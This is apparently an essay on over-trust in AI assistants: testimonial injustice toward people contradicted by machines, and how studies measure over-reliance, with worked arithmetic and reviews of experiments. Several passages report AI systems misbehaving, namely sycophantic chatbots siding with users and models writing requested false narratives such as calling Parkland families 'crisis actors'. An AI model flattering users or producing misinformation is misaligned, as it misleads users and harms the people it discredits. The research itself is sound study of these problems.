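Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether an unusual pain could come from her new medicine, and it keeps giving her advice about posture however she rephrases the question. A doctor who brushed her off out of prejudice would do her an injustice. A chatbot has no bad motives, as far as anyone knows, so any injustice must be done by the people who built it or replaced the doctor with it. Over-trust makes the outcome worse, because a patient who thinks the chatbot is almost never wrong is more likely to drop a good question.

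A flattering assistant could harm its user in the opposite way. Fricker's puffed-up man became arrogant because people kept deferring to him. A user whose assistant admires all her ideas might become arrogant too, but only if she takes its admiration as evidence that the ideas are good, as someone who over-trusts it will. Fricker concedes that excess credibility can amount to a testimonial injustice when it accumulates, but this may not cover the user, because the man owed his inflated credibility to social prejudice in his favour, while a chatbot may flatter everybody.

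### When a person and a machine disagree

The most likely victim of testimonial injustice is a third person who contradicts the machine. Suppose a warehouse worker tells her manager that a missing delivery never arrived, but the firm's AI assistant indicates that it did. The manager has no prior view. On questions like this, the worker and the assistant are each right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

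If the delivery never arrived, the chance of getting these two reports is 0.7 × 0.3, because the worker is right and the assistant is wrong. If it did arrive, the chance is 0.3 × 0.7, which is the same, so the worker's claim has a 50% probability of being true. Now suppose the manager thinks that the assistant is right 95% of the time. The two chances become 0.7 × 0.05, or 0.035, and 0.3 × 0.95, or 0.285, so the probability he gives her claim falls to 0.035/0.32, or about 11%.

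The manager hasn't underrated the worker, since he still thinks, correctly, that she is right 70% of the time. If he judged the assistant correctly, he would have to think she was right only 22% of the time to do the same damage. Support from colleagues would also help her less than it should. If two equally reliable colleagues independently backed her up, the manager would still be only 40% sure of her claim. If he judged the assistant correctly, support from just one of them would make him 70% sure.

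In a hundred such questions, the worker and the assistant will disagree about 42 times, and she will be right in 21 of those cases. The manager will side with the assistant every time. On the other 58 they agree, and she benefits from his over-trust because it makes him more confident in her claims than he should be.

Over time, the assistant's credibility excess can also lead to a credibility deficit for the worker. Suppose the manager judges her reliability by how often she agrees with the assistant, which is 58% of the time. If he thinks the assistant is right 95% of the time, he will conclude that she is right only about 59% of the time, though she is actually right 70% of the time. He has no prejudice against her, and his arithmetic is correct.

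If the assistant really is right 95% of the time, the manager should give her claim only an 11% chance of being true. If she is telling the truth, she is unlucky, but he hasn't over-trusted the assistant. So a person who is disbelieved because of a machine's output can't show that she has suffered an injustice just by showing that she was right.

A defender of Fricker could say that even when the assistant is right only 70% of the time, the worker has received all the credibility she was due and has simply lost an argument, like the person who was right about the restaurant. But even if credibility isn't scarce, belief in her claim is, because the delivery either arrived or didn't, and any confidence the manager adds to one possibility must be subtracted from the other. Dyck likewise treats confidence in true claims as the scarce good. And if the manager starts to suspect that the worker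 stole the delivery, her honesty is in question, which meets Lackey's condition for credibility to be scarce.

The worker can lose out even when the assistant confirms her story, if the manager believes it only because of that confirmation. Lackey argues that men who accept a woman's claim only because other men make it too still wrong her, because they aren't taking her word for it. Luzzi, in *Testimonial Injustice Without Credibility Deficit (or Excess)*, describes a similar slight, in which hearers accept that what members of a group say is true but, out of prejudice, deny that the speakers know it. A manager who believes his staff only after checking with the assistant may come close to this. Without prejudice, though, he may be merely rude, and checking a report about a missing delivery is often sensible.

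### Does the machine have to be a speaker?

Lackey herself appears to rule out an injustice in cases like the worker's. She writes that it is morally enough to give beliefs about coffee cups their due, even while giving beliefs about computers more than theirs, because questions of justice don't arise for most non-persons. But this compares a computer with a coffee cup, neither of which can be wronged, and doesn't address a dispute between a computer and a person. When the manager overrates a machine, the worker is disbelieved, just as when the manager overrates another person.

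One part of Lackey's argument is harder to apply to AI. The women on the research team she describes suffer both because their colleagues don't believe them and because they rank below the men. A manager who ranks an AI assistant above all his staff doesn't change how they rank relative to one another. That is arguably less insulting than ranking the women below the men, though it may not comfort the staff much.

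Lackey's rule for hearers covers the relevant members of a conversation or community, so it may matter whether an assistant counts as one. Most philosophers of testimony would say it doesn't. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds that this view assumes a testifier must intend to tell someone something, be open to judgement as a rational and responsible agent, and be something that people can trust rather than merely rely on. Lackey has argued that people acquire testimonial beliefs only from persons, who have desires and motives of their own. Sanford Goldberg observes that when a computer gives false information, people blame the programmer or the way someone used the program. Elizabeth Fricker (not Miranda Fricker) calls automated train announcements "fake testimony", though she accepts that passengers can have good grounds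 for believing them.

Freiman proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony". It covers statements that a machine generates and delivers with no other human directly involved, and that people experience as similar to human speech. The category accounts for the fact that people learn from chatbots by understanding sentences, rather than by reading a dial, without requiring anyone to attribute intentions to the machine. But whether an output seems human depends partly on the audience, so it's hard to see how seeming human could settle questions of responsibility.

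For the worker, not much depends on whether a machine can testify. She is a speaker on anyone's theory, and her manager could unfairly disbelieve her because of a faulty scale, which nobody thinks of as testifying. Lackey's rule could be widened to cover any source that a hearer weighs against a speaker. The debate matters more for blame. If Goldberg is right that a computer can't answer for its output, anyone harmed by its false report has to blame the manager who believed the report, the firm that installed the computer, or the developer.

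### Generative AI and groups of people

Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, treat over-trust as part of the injustice. In their view, testimonial injustice between people involves a credibility deficit for the speaker, but testimonial injustice involving an algorithm requires a credibility excess for the algorithm, meaning that people believe its account over that of the person or group it discredits.

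Kay and colleagues distinguish amplified testimonial injustice, in which a model reproduces prejudices from its training text, from manipulative testimonial injustice, in which people use a model to fabricate material that discredits others. As an example of amplification, they cite a January 2023 test in which NewsGuard, an organisation that tracks misinformation, prompted GPT-3.5 to write up 100 false narratives. It wrote 80 of them, including one that called the grieving families of the 2018 Parkland school shooting "crisis actors". GPT-4 wrote all 100 that March. Kay and colleagues acknowledge that the test only simulated misinformation. The models wrote what the testers requested, and the test didn't measure whether any reader believed it. It therefore doesn't show the credibility excess that their account requires.

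They also describe two kinds of hermeneutical injustice, which concerns people's ability to understand and express their experiences. A model may lack the concepts to represent a group's experience, or it may give some people worse access to information because of who they are. In one study they cite, GPT-3.5 gave lower average death tolls for airstrikes on alleged Kurdish militants when asked in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language. A Turkish reader who over-trusts those figures might disbelieve a Kurdish witness who reports more deaths, even if the reader has nothing against Kurds.

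An assistant can lead people to disbelieve a group's testimony even without a credibility excess. Suppose it is right 95% of the time overall, but most of its mistakes concern one small minority. A reader who is 95% sure of everything it tells him trusts it in line with its overall record, but he will often disbelieve members of that minority when they are right. If he has no evidence that its record is uneven, he isn't over-trusting it. The minority is still harmed, but if anyone is at fault, it is those who knew about the errors or should have looked for them.

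Kay and colleagues argue that models tend to reproduce the voices most common online and leave out marginalised ones. If so, people whose lives the training text describes badly will have to contradict assistants more often than others do. A hearer who over-trusts an assistant to the same degree no matter who contradicts it will then disbelieve those people much more often than others.

### Can faith in machines be a prejudice?

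Even if the manager's over-trust harms the worker, Miranda Fricker would call it a testimonial injustice only if prejudice caused it. If he has just started using the assistant and believes the developer's advertisements, his error is innocent. If he has never bothered to read the reports of the assistant's mistakes, he is careless, but Fricker does not count careless errors as testimonial injustices either.

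Believing that machines are objective could still be a kind of prejudice. In a definition that Davis quotes, Fricker describes negative identity prejudice as a widely held association between a social group and some discreditable trait, which resists counter-evidence because the people who hold it have an ethically bad emotional investment in it. The idea that computers don't make mistakes the way people do may well be widely held, and some people resist evidence against it. A manager does this if he explains away each of the assistant's errors as a glitch but treats each of the worker's as typical of her. It is harder to say whether his motive is ethically bad. He may just like quick answers, or he may think that warehouse staff are shifty and be glad of a machine that lets him ignore them.

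The other difficulty is that machines aren't a social group. But Fricker also describes journal referees who are prejudiced against a research method, and she counts the result as an incidental injustice. A manager who dogmatically dismisses whatever people report from memory resembles those referees and gives the worker a credibility deficit. If he judges her memory fairly and overrates only the machine, she suffers no credibility deficit and therefore, on Fricker's account, no injustice.

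Luzzi would not require a credibility deficit for testimonial injustice. He imagines Kelly, a Black lawyer with an upper-class accent, whose colleague Alex has a racial prejudice that lowers Kelly's credibility and a class prejudice that raises it. The two cancel out, so Alex gives Kelly exactly the credibility Kelly deserves. Luzzi argues that Alex still wrongs Kelly, because prejudice shaped the judgement. He adds that when the credibility of two people is in competition, prejudice about either of them is enough. If faith in machines is a prejudice, this would make the manager guilty of an injustice even though he judged the worker correctly. But Luzzi has human rivals in mind, and his examples are prejudices about race, class and sex that are objectionable in themselves. Exaggerated respect for computers may be foolish, but it isn't obviously objectionable in the same way.

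If the manager would have believed the assistant over women but not over equally reliable men who contradicted it, ordinary sexism explains the injustice, without any theory of prejudice about machines. If he would have believed it over anyone, he has probably harmed the worker through a mistake, for which he may well be to blame, without doing her a testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense. Lackey's broader account gives the worker a better case, particularly since Lackey counts expertise as a social identity that can attract unwarranted credibility. But she still requires some kind of prejudice, and trusting a machine because it has usually been right is not a prejudice.

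### Competing with machines for trust at work

*When Trust is Zero Sum* (Malone, Afroogh and colleagues, 2024) describes how sexism and trust in AI could combine. Studies have found that patients rate female doctors less favourably than male ones. If patients trust an AI system less than male doctors but more than equally good female doctors, it will replace the women and not the men.

Malone and colleagues call trust a rivalrous good, meaning that when one party gets it, another goes without. If a doctor and a computer program recommend incompatible treatments, the patient can follow only one of them. They accept that trust isn't always rivalrous, since people can sometimes combine conflicting advice or hedge. They also argue that workers can lose trust to AI while keeping their jobs, as when an employer requires them to consult the system, defer to it or reach agreement with it before they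 act. Malone and colleagues regard this as an epistemic harm because it fails to recognise qualified people as experts. It becomes an injustice when identity prejudice determines who suffers it. Their possible example is a workplace where doctors are allowed to use their own discretion but nurses, most of whom are women, must reach a consensus with an AI.

Whether these workers are denied trust they are entitled to depends on how reliable they and the system are. If an AI catches dosing errors that nurses miss, requiring nurses to check with it needn't be any more insulting than requiring a second nurse to sign for a dose. Exempting the doctors is harder to defend. A hospital that makes only the nurses check needs evidence that checking helps nurses more than doctors, and without it the rule looks like prejudice about whose judgement counts.

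A worker whose manager keeps believing a machine over her may also stop speaking up. Luzzi mentions Dotson's argument that people can suffer testimonial injustice when they keep quiet because they justifiably expect that nobody will take them seriously. In the warehouse, the worker's most useful reports are the 21 in a hundred in which she is right and the assistant is wrong. If she stops making them, the manager loses some of his best evidence that he trusts the assistant too much.

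## How over-trust is measured

Few studies measure both how strongly people believe an assistant's answers and how strongly their evidence supports those answers. Questionnaires record people's attitudes, and most experiments record whether people follow an answer. Every common measure is therefore an indirect measure of over-trust, and a sensible person can score as over-trusting on most of them.

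### Trust questionnaires

Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, cite an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires. The most popular one dates from 2000, when Jian, Bisantz and Drury wrote it for automated systems in general. People rate twelve statements from 1 to 7. Seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable", and five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive". Many researchers reverse the distrust ratings, so that a 6 becomes a 2, and average the lot:

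trust score = (sum of the 7 trust ratings + sum of the 5 reversed distrust ratings) ÷ 12

Reverse-scoring the distrust statements and averaging them with the trust statements assumes that distrust is simply a lack of trust. Scharowski and colleagues had 1,485 people watch and rate trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems, and found that two separate scales fitted the ratings better than one. With a single score, someone who finds an assistant both useful and somewhat deceptive, and rates every statement 6 out of 7, gets a trust score of 4.3, close to the 4 given to someone with no opinion who always picks the middle. The twelfth statement, "I am familiar with the system", also counts towards trust, even if the person is familiar with the system's mistakes.

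A trust score from a questionnaire can't be compared with an assistant's accuracy. If the assistant is right 80% of the time, nobody can say whether a score of 5.5 out of 7 is too high. A questionnaire can show that one group trusts an assistant more than another does, but not that either group over-trusts it.

How much people say they trust AI is also a poor guide to how much they rely on it. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, found a correlation of 0.425 between participants' trust ratings and how often they followed the AI's recommendation, so stated trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in following. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes students who expressed low trust in AI, citing its hallucinations and weak mathematics, but relied on it heavily, partly because of social barriers to asking a human expert.

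Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong lowered their trust in its performance by 0.11 standard deviations. Their belief that they had been in the right fell nearly as much, by 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations depending on the banner's wording, but the study couldn't distinguish a fall of that size from zero. The difference between the banner's effects on trust and on belief may therefore be smaller than the paper's title suggests. The better evidence that the banner changed trust more than influence is that it did not make people more willing to make amends.

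A remedy that lowers trust scores may leave people just as misled, and a low score doesn't rule out over-trust. A general trust rating also averages over answers the person believes and ones she doubts.

### Accepting wrong answers

The simplest behavioural measure is the share of wrong answers that people accept:

acceptance of wrong advice = wrong answers accepted ÷ wrong answers given

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 13 reported a measure of this kind, usually under the name "over-reliance". The measure doesn't show whether the assistant changed anyone's mind. If an assistant says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and a participant already thought so, she counts as over-relying, even though the assistant only failed to correct her.

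Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, use a different denominator:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

The false-trust rate depends heavily on how accurate the assistant is. Someone who accepts every answer has a false-trust rate of 50% if the assistant is right half the time and 5% if it is right 95% of the time, though she is equally uncritical in both cases.

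The two rates can move in opposite directions. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, the paper's index of false trust was 47.3% among participants who saw only the AI's answers and 43.9% among those who also saw an explanation arguing for each answer. But the explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, and the acceptance rate for wrong answers works out at about 54% without explanations and 58% with them. The paper's conclusion that such explanations increase false trust is therefore true of the simpler rate but not of its own index.

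Other researchers look at whether people check AI outputs. *The Decision to Verify* counts the web pages that participants visit and separates AI tools from other sites, since asking a second chatbot is a weaker check than opening a source such as a timetable. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) looks for patterns in logs of copying, pasting and scrolling. But a failure to check is hard to interpret, because the person may already know the answer or checking may not be worth the time.

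### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice. Weight of advice is the fraction of the distance they cover:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A traveller guesses that a journey takes 40 minutes, hears 60 from an assistant and settles on 55. The estimate moved 15 minutes of the 20-minute gap between the first guess and the advice, so the traveller gave the advice a weight of 15/20, or 0.75. This formula is undefined when the advice matches the first guess, because the denominator is zero, and it gives erratic results when the two are close.

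Whether a weight of 0.75 is too high depends on how accurate the traveller and the assistant are. If both are unbiased and their errors are independent, the weight that minimises the expected squared error of her final estimate is *s*²/(*s*² + *t*²), where *s* is the standard deviation of her own errors and *t* that of the assistant's. If *s* is 20 minutes and *t* is 10, the best weight is 400/500, or 0.8, so she has trusted the assistant slightly too little. If the figures are swapped, the best weight is 0.2 and she has trusted it far too much. Someone can also have the right average weight but fail to distinguish good advice from bad, for example by moving 80% of the way towards every piece of advice.

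### Switching and resisting

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have participants answer a question, see the AI's advice and then answer again. They count only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ, because when the two agree nobody can tell whose judgement the participant relied on. They then calculate a pair of rates:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the person was wrong and the advice right

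relative self-reliance = refusals of wrong advice ÷ cases where the person was right and the advice wrong

A person who could always tell good advice from bad would score 1 on both rates. Someone who switches at random 30% of the time would score 0.3 on the first and 0.7 on the second. Random switching at any frequency makes the two rates add up to 1, so the amount by which the sum exceeds 1 indicates how well a person tells good advice from bad.

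Participants in Schemmer and colleagues' study had to spot fake hotel reviews. Those who saw advice without explanations switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, so they mostly kept their own answers whether the advice was right or wrong. Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9% rate of resisting wrong advice as a sign that people could recognise it, but these participants resisted right advice almost as often. Their rates of switching to right advice and resisting wrong advice add up to 1.01, where 1 would mean they didn't distinguish between the two at all. With explanations, the sum rose to 1.08.

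An explanation can change how often people accept right advice without equally changing how often they reject wrong advice, and reporting only one of these rates, or combining them, hides the difference. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that example-based explanations made people better at switching to right advice but worse at resisting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a combined measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%).

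The paired rates leave out cases where the assistant agrees with a person's first answer. An assistant that confirms a mistake can make the person surer of it, and the rates don't measure this epistemic harm. Making people commit to an answer first is also artificial, since many users ask an assistant because they have no answer.

### A hundred disagreements

Suppose a user and an assistant disagree on 100 two-option questions, and the assistant is right on 70 of them. The user switches to its answer on 63 of those 70 and on 24 of the other 30. She has followed 80% of the wrong advice, yet she ends up with 69 right answers, 63 from switching and 6 from keeping her own. She would have had 70 if she had always switched and 30 if she had never switched.

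Now suppose she switches at the same rates, but the assistant is right on only 30 of the 100 questions. She switches on 27 of those 30 and on 56 of the other 70, which leaves her with 27 + 14, or 41 right answers. She would have had 70 if she had ignored the assistant. She accepts 80% of the wrong advice in both cases, but the assistant more than doubles her score in the first and lowers it by 29 in the second. The rate at which a person accepts wrong advice measures how susceptible they are, but the resulting harm also depends on how often the assistant is wrong.

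If *q* is the share of disagreements on which the assistant is right, *h* is her rate of switching to right advice and *f* is her rate of switching to wrong advice, her share of right answers is *qh* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*). With her rates of 90% and 80%, she does better than she would by ignoring the assistant when *q* is above about 47%, and better than she would by always following its advice when *q* is below about 67%. If the assistant were right on 60 of the 100 questions, she would score 62, compared with 40 for ignoring it and 60 for always following its advice.

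Whether a person should follow an assistant over their own judgment depends on how often the assistant is right when they disagree, which can be far from its overall accuracy. If an expert is right 97% of the time on two-option questions, an assistant is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, then the assistant is right in only about 37% of their disagreements, so the expert would do better to keep their own answer.

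The 80% figure doesn't show that the user over-trusted the assistant, either. If she had no way to tell the 30 wrong answers from the 70 right ones, her best policy was to switch every time. Keeping her own answer prevented 6 mistakes but caused 7, so she would have done slightly better by always switching.

### Confidence in particular answers

Researchers can measure what people believe more directly by asking them how likely each answer is to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, did this with multiple-choice and trivia questions. Participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. Steyvers and colleagues also calculated the model's confidence, which participants couldn't see, from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

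They measured calibration by sorting answers into bins according to confidence and comparing average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

expected calibration error = the sum over all bins of (answers in the bin ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Suppose a user is 90% sure of each of 50 answers, of which 35 are right, and 60% sure of each of another 50, of which 30 are right. Her confidence is 20 percentage points too high on the first set and accurate on the second, so her calibration error, the average of the two, is 0.10. The calibration gap is the difference between people's calibration error and the model's.

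Discrimination is measured by the area under the curve, or AUC, which is how often a person is more confident in the right answer across all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. This difference is called the discrimination gap.

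Calibration error treats under-trust and over-trust alike. It also doesn't measure discrimination, which is how well a user's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. AUC measures discrimination but ignores calibration. A user who is 99% sure of every right answer and 98% sure of every wrong one gets a perfect AUC, though she believes many falsehoods. The squared-error score used earlier to weigh the harm to a believer is sensitive to both poor calibration and poor discrimination.

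The gaps show how poorly an answer's wording conveys the model's confidence. They don't show that readers were unreasonable, because readers couldn't see that confidence. Even if they could see it perfectly, they would still hold some false beliefs. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that models' confidence typically scores between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions, and gives an example in which cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% would mean discarding more than half of a model's correct answers.

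### Separating excess reliance from poor discrimination

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) begins with a contradiction in earlier research. People working with an AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should follow it more. But many of their mistakes come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they should follow it less. Both findings apply to the user who scored 69.

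Guo and colleagues resolve this by comparing a person's actual score, *B*, with three others. The baseline, *R*₀, is the better of always following the AI and never following it. The benchmark, *R*, is the expected score of an ideally rational person who decides case by case, using everything on display and knowing how accuracy varies with it. The last score, *R*ᵐ, is what this ideal person would get if she had to follow the AI as often as the real person did. Then:

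reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ᵐ) ÷ (*R* − *R*₀)

discrimination loss = (*R*ᵐ − *B*) ÷ (*R* − *R*₀)

Suppose that 60 of the 100 disagreements were about trains and 40 about local buses, and that the assistant was right on 54 of the train questions but only 16 of the bus questions. An ideal user would follow the assistant on trains and trust herself on buses, which gives a benchmark score of 54 + 24, or 78. The baseline is 70. The real user switched to the assistant's answer 87 times. If she had switched on all 60 train questions and 27 of the bus questions, the best use of 87 switches, her expected score would have been 54 + 10.8 + 7.8, or 72.6. She scored 69. Of the 9 right answers she lost compared with the benchmark, 5.4 were due to switching too often and 3.6 to switching on the wrong questions. Dividing these by the 8 points between baseline and benchmark gives a reliance loss of 0.675 and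 a discrimination loss of 0.45.

The right remedy depends on whether people follow the AI too often or follow it on the wrong questions. In an earlier experiment with questions from a law-school admission test, Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this did little harm to their performance. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Helping people spot the AI's weak answers might therefore have improved their performance a lot, while telling them to trust it less would have made little difference.

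However, the benchmark assumes knowledge that participants seldom have, so a person with reasonable beliefs can still fall short of it, as with Lee and See's measure. The benchmark is also hard to estimate when every question is different, because a computer can find patterns in the data that nobody could have used in advance. Guo and colleagues checked their results with a coarser grouping of the questions. If nothing separates good advice from bad, *R* equals *R*₀ and neither loss can be calculated, because both require dividing by zero. The framework also allows only a choice between two answers, with no option to pause and check.

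Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, include checking and its price. Their measure is regret:

regret = expected total cost of the chosen action − expected total cost of the best action

Chu and Huang calculate both costs from the rules of the scenario and the evidence so far, assuming the best possible decisions afterwards. In one scenario, an archive team can pay 0.30 to test a source, but the test reduces its expected losses by only 0.046. Paying for it produces a regret of about 0.25, even if the source turns out to be excellent. This benchmark comes closer to the definition of over-trust than the others do, because the ideal decision-maker knows only what the real one has been able to learn. It also penalises excessive suspicion. But the scenarios state every probability, which people rarely know in practice, and the study tested seven language models rather than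 people.

Using language models in place of people creates a problem, because a model's confidence rating may be a poor measure of how sure a person would be after reading the same text. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used two language models as stand-ins for non-expert readers and found that written explanations of energy forecasts didn't improve accuracy on any of five tasks.

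### Who is in the sample and what they see

Some studies let people decide whether to consult the assistant, then calculate acceptance only among those who did. This can make a successful warning look like a failure. Suppose all the assistant's answers in a test are wrong. Without a warning, 60 of 100 people consult it and 36 believe it, an acceptance rate of 60%. With a warning, the more doubtful people stay away, so 30 of 100 consult it and 24 believe it. The acceptance rate rises to 80%, even though a third fewer people are misled. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting results for everyone assigned to each group, including those who never consulted the assistant.

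Researchers also tend to fix the error rate, usually at a much higher level than users meet in practice. Schemmer and colleagues' AI was 86% accurate, but they selected 16 reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. They didn't tell participants how accurate it was and gave no feedback during the main task. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, which left the models with accuracies between 50% and 63%. A participant who expects an AI product to be right nine times out of ten will look over-trusting in such a test, even if that expectation is reasonable in everyday use.

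Experiments on over-trust often use an assistant that makes many mistakes. As Palod and colleagues point out, if the assistant is almost always right, people who accept everything do well and the experiment can't distinguish them from people who think about the answers. But the results need adjusting for the assistant's error rate before anyone draws conclusions about harm. If people accept 80% of wrong answers, they accept 40 false answers in every 100 from an assistant that is wrong half the time, but only 4 from one that is wrong 5% of the time. This adjustment assumes that people would accept the same share of wrong answers from a better or worse assistant. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared assistants that were right 0%, 50% or 100% of the time, and found that people adjusted their reliance only when they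 learned the correct answers after each conversation.

A test that contains only wrong answers can't detect under-trust, because someone who rejects everything gets a perfect score. Jones and colleagues avoid this by including an assistant that is always right. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 13 measured over-reliance and only 8 measured under-reliance. If a stern warning made the user with the 100 disagreements switch only 20% of the time, whether the advice was right or wrong, her acceptance of wrong advice would fall from 80% to 20%. But if the assistant were right on 70 of the questions, her score would also fall, from 69 to 38.

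### Measuring the harm itself

Even a perfect measure of reliance would show only what people did with an answer, often within minutes of reading it. To find out whether they came away with a false belief, a researcher could randomly assign some people to an assistant that gives a wrong answer, and others to a reference book or no source. Weeks later, everyone would answer the same question without the assistant, mixed in with unrelated ones. The difference between the groups in how many people hold the false belief, and how firmly, would estimate the lasting harm. Repeating the test after correcting the false belief would show whether it persists. Raees and Papangelis note that most studies measure each interaction separately and few follow how reliance develops over time.

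Measuring willingness to suspend judgement requires an "I don't know" option, which most two-option experiments lack. Participants also need a reason to use it. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and "I don't know" scores zero, answering gains points on average only when the participant is more than 75% likely to be right. A participant who over-trusts the assistant will answer even when its record doesn't justify that much confidence, while one who under-trusts it will choose "I don't know" on questions she could safely have answered.

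The ability to give reasons for an answer matters even when the assistant was right. To test it, researchers could ask people to defend an answer without looking back at the conversation, respond to a good objection and apply the same idea to a new case. "The assistant told me" can be a good reason, as it can be with a pharmacist, but only if the person knows something about how reliable the assistant is on that topic. *Show me the evidence* comes close to this test by recording whether participants used the underlying evidence in their decisions. Participants who trusted the AI more used the evidence less, with a correlation of −0.29. Trust may have made them careless, or people who looked at the evidence may have found reasons to trust the AI less.

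## Experiments in which the assistant gives wrong answers

To test whether people believe an assistant when it is wrong, researchers can make it give wrong answers on purpose and compare the people who use it with volunteers who have no assistant. The drawback is that people may have good reasons for relying on the assistant, just as a driver can reasonably follow a satnav without knowing that someone has tampered with it.

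### Puzzles with an assistant on hand

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles bring a tempting wrong answer to mind before the right one. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants with an assistant (GPT-4o) could consult it on each puzzle or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation.

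In Study 1, 121 people without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Another 238 people, who could consult the assistant, solved 71.0% of the puzzles when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. Both figures include puzzles on which they didn't consult it. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong.

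That last figure is behind the claim that people accept wrong AI answers 80% of the time. The rate covers only puzzles on which people had consulted the assistant, as Shaw said in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, but The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* omits this condition. People consulted the assistant on 52.8% of the puzzles for which it had a wrong answer, so they consulted it and gave its wrong answer on about 42% of all such puzzles. Across all three studies, including groups with a time limit or a cash reward, people who consulted the assistant when it was wrong gave its answer 73.2% of the time, overrode it and got the puzzle right 19.7% of the time, and overrode it with a mistake of their own 7.1% of the time.

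The assistant's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, so neither 80% nor 73% measures how often it caused a mistake. Participants without it got 54% of the puzzles wrong. When the assistant gave wrong answers, it lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all puzzles. Assuming it had no effect on people who didn't consult it, that is about 27 correct answers lost per hundred consultations. On the same assumption, it added about 46 per hundred when it gave correct answers.

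Overall, participants with this assistant solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 45.8% for people working alone, even though the assistant was wrong about half the time. At the same rates, any assistant that was right more than 36% of the time would have improved on working alone.

The assistant raised participants' confidence more than their accuracy. They rated their overall confidence at 77.0% on average with the assistant and 65.3% without it. If these ratings can be read as the share of puzzles people thought they had solved, those with the assistant overestimated themselves by about 26 points and those without it by about 20. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not detectably less confident.

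Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides one's intuition and reasoning. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands a task to a tool such as a calculator but keeps thinking. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the two by whether the output replaces the user's judgement or supports it.

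The experiments didn't measure how carefully participants examined the assistant's answers. Shaw and Nave count participants as surrendering if they consulted a wrong assistant and gave its answer, and as offloading if they overrode it and got the puzzle right. Someone who read the assistant's explanation carefully and found it convincing therefore counts as surrendering, while someone who copied a right answer without reading the explanation doesn't. People who scored higher on a short trust questionnaire followed wrong answers more often, which suggests that trust plays a part. But they filled it in after the puzzles, so the session may have affected their scores.

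In Study 2, a 30-second limit cut participants' accuracy without the assistant from 46.9% to 32.6%. People who consulted the assistant under this limit followed its wrong answers (72.3%) about as often as its right ones (67.4%). Those who used it at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong.

In Study 3, some participants earned twenty cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. When they consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they followed it 57.7% of the time, compared with 80.0% for participants who had neither the rewards nor the feedback. They also followed right answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. The 57.7% includes the first puzzle, which participants answered before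 receiving any feedback.

But a wrong assistant lowered the rewarded group's accuracy at least as much as the unrewarded group's. The rewarded group solved 64.2% of puzzles without the assistant and 45.5% when it was wrong, a drop of about 19 points. The unrewarded group fell from 42.4% to 30.7%, a drop of about 12. The rewarded group could solve more puzzles unaided, so they had more correct answers to lose when they accepted a wrong one. Each person did only one puzzle without the assistant, though, so the difference between the two drops may be due to chance. The study also introduced money and feedback together, so it can't show which of them made the difference.

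### Giving up "I don't know"

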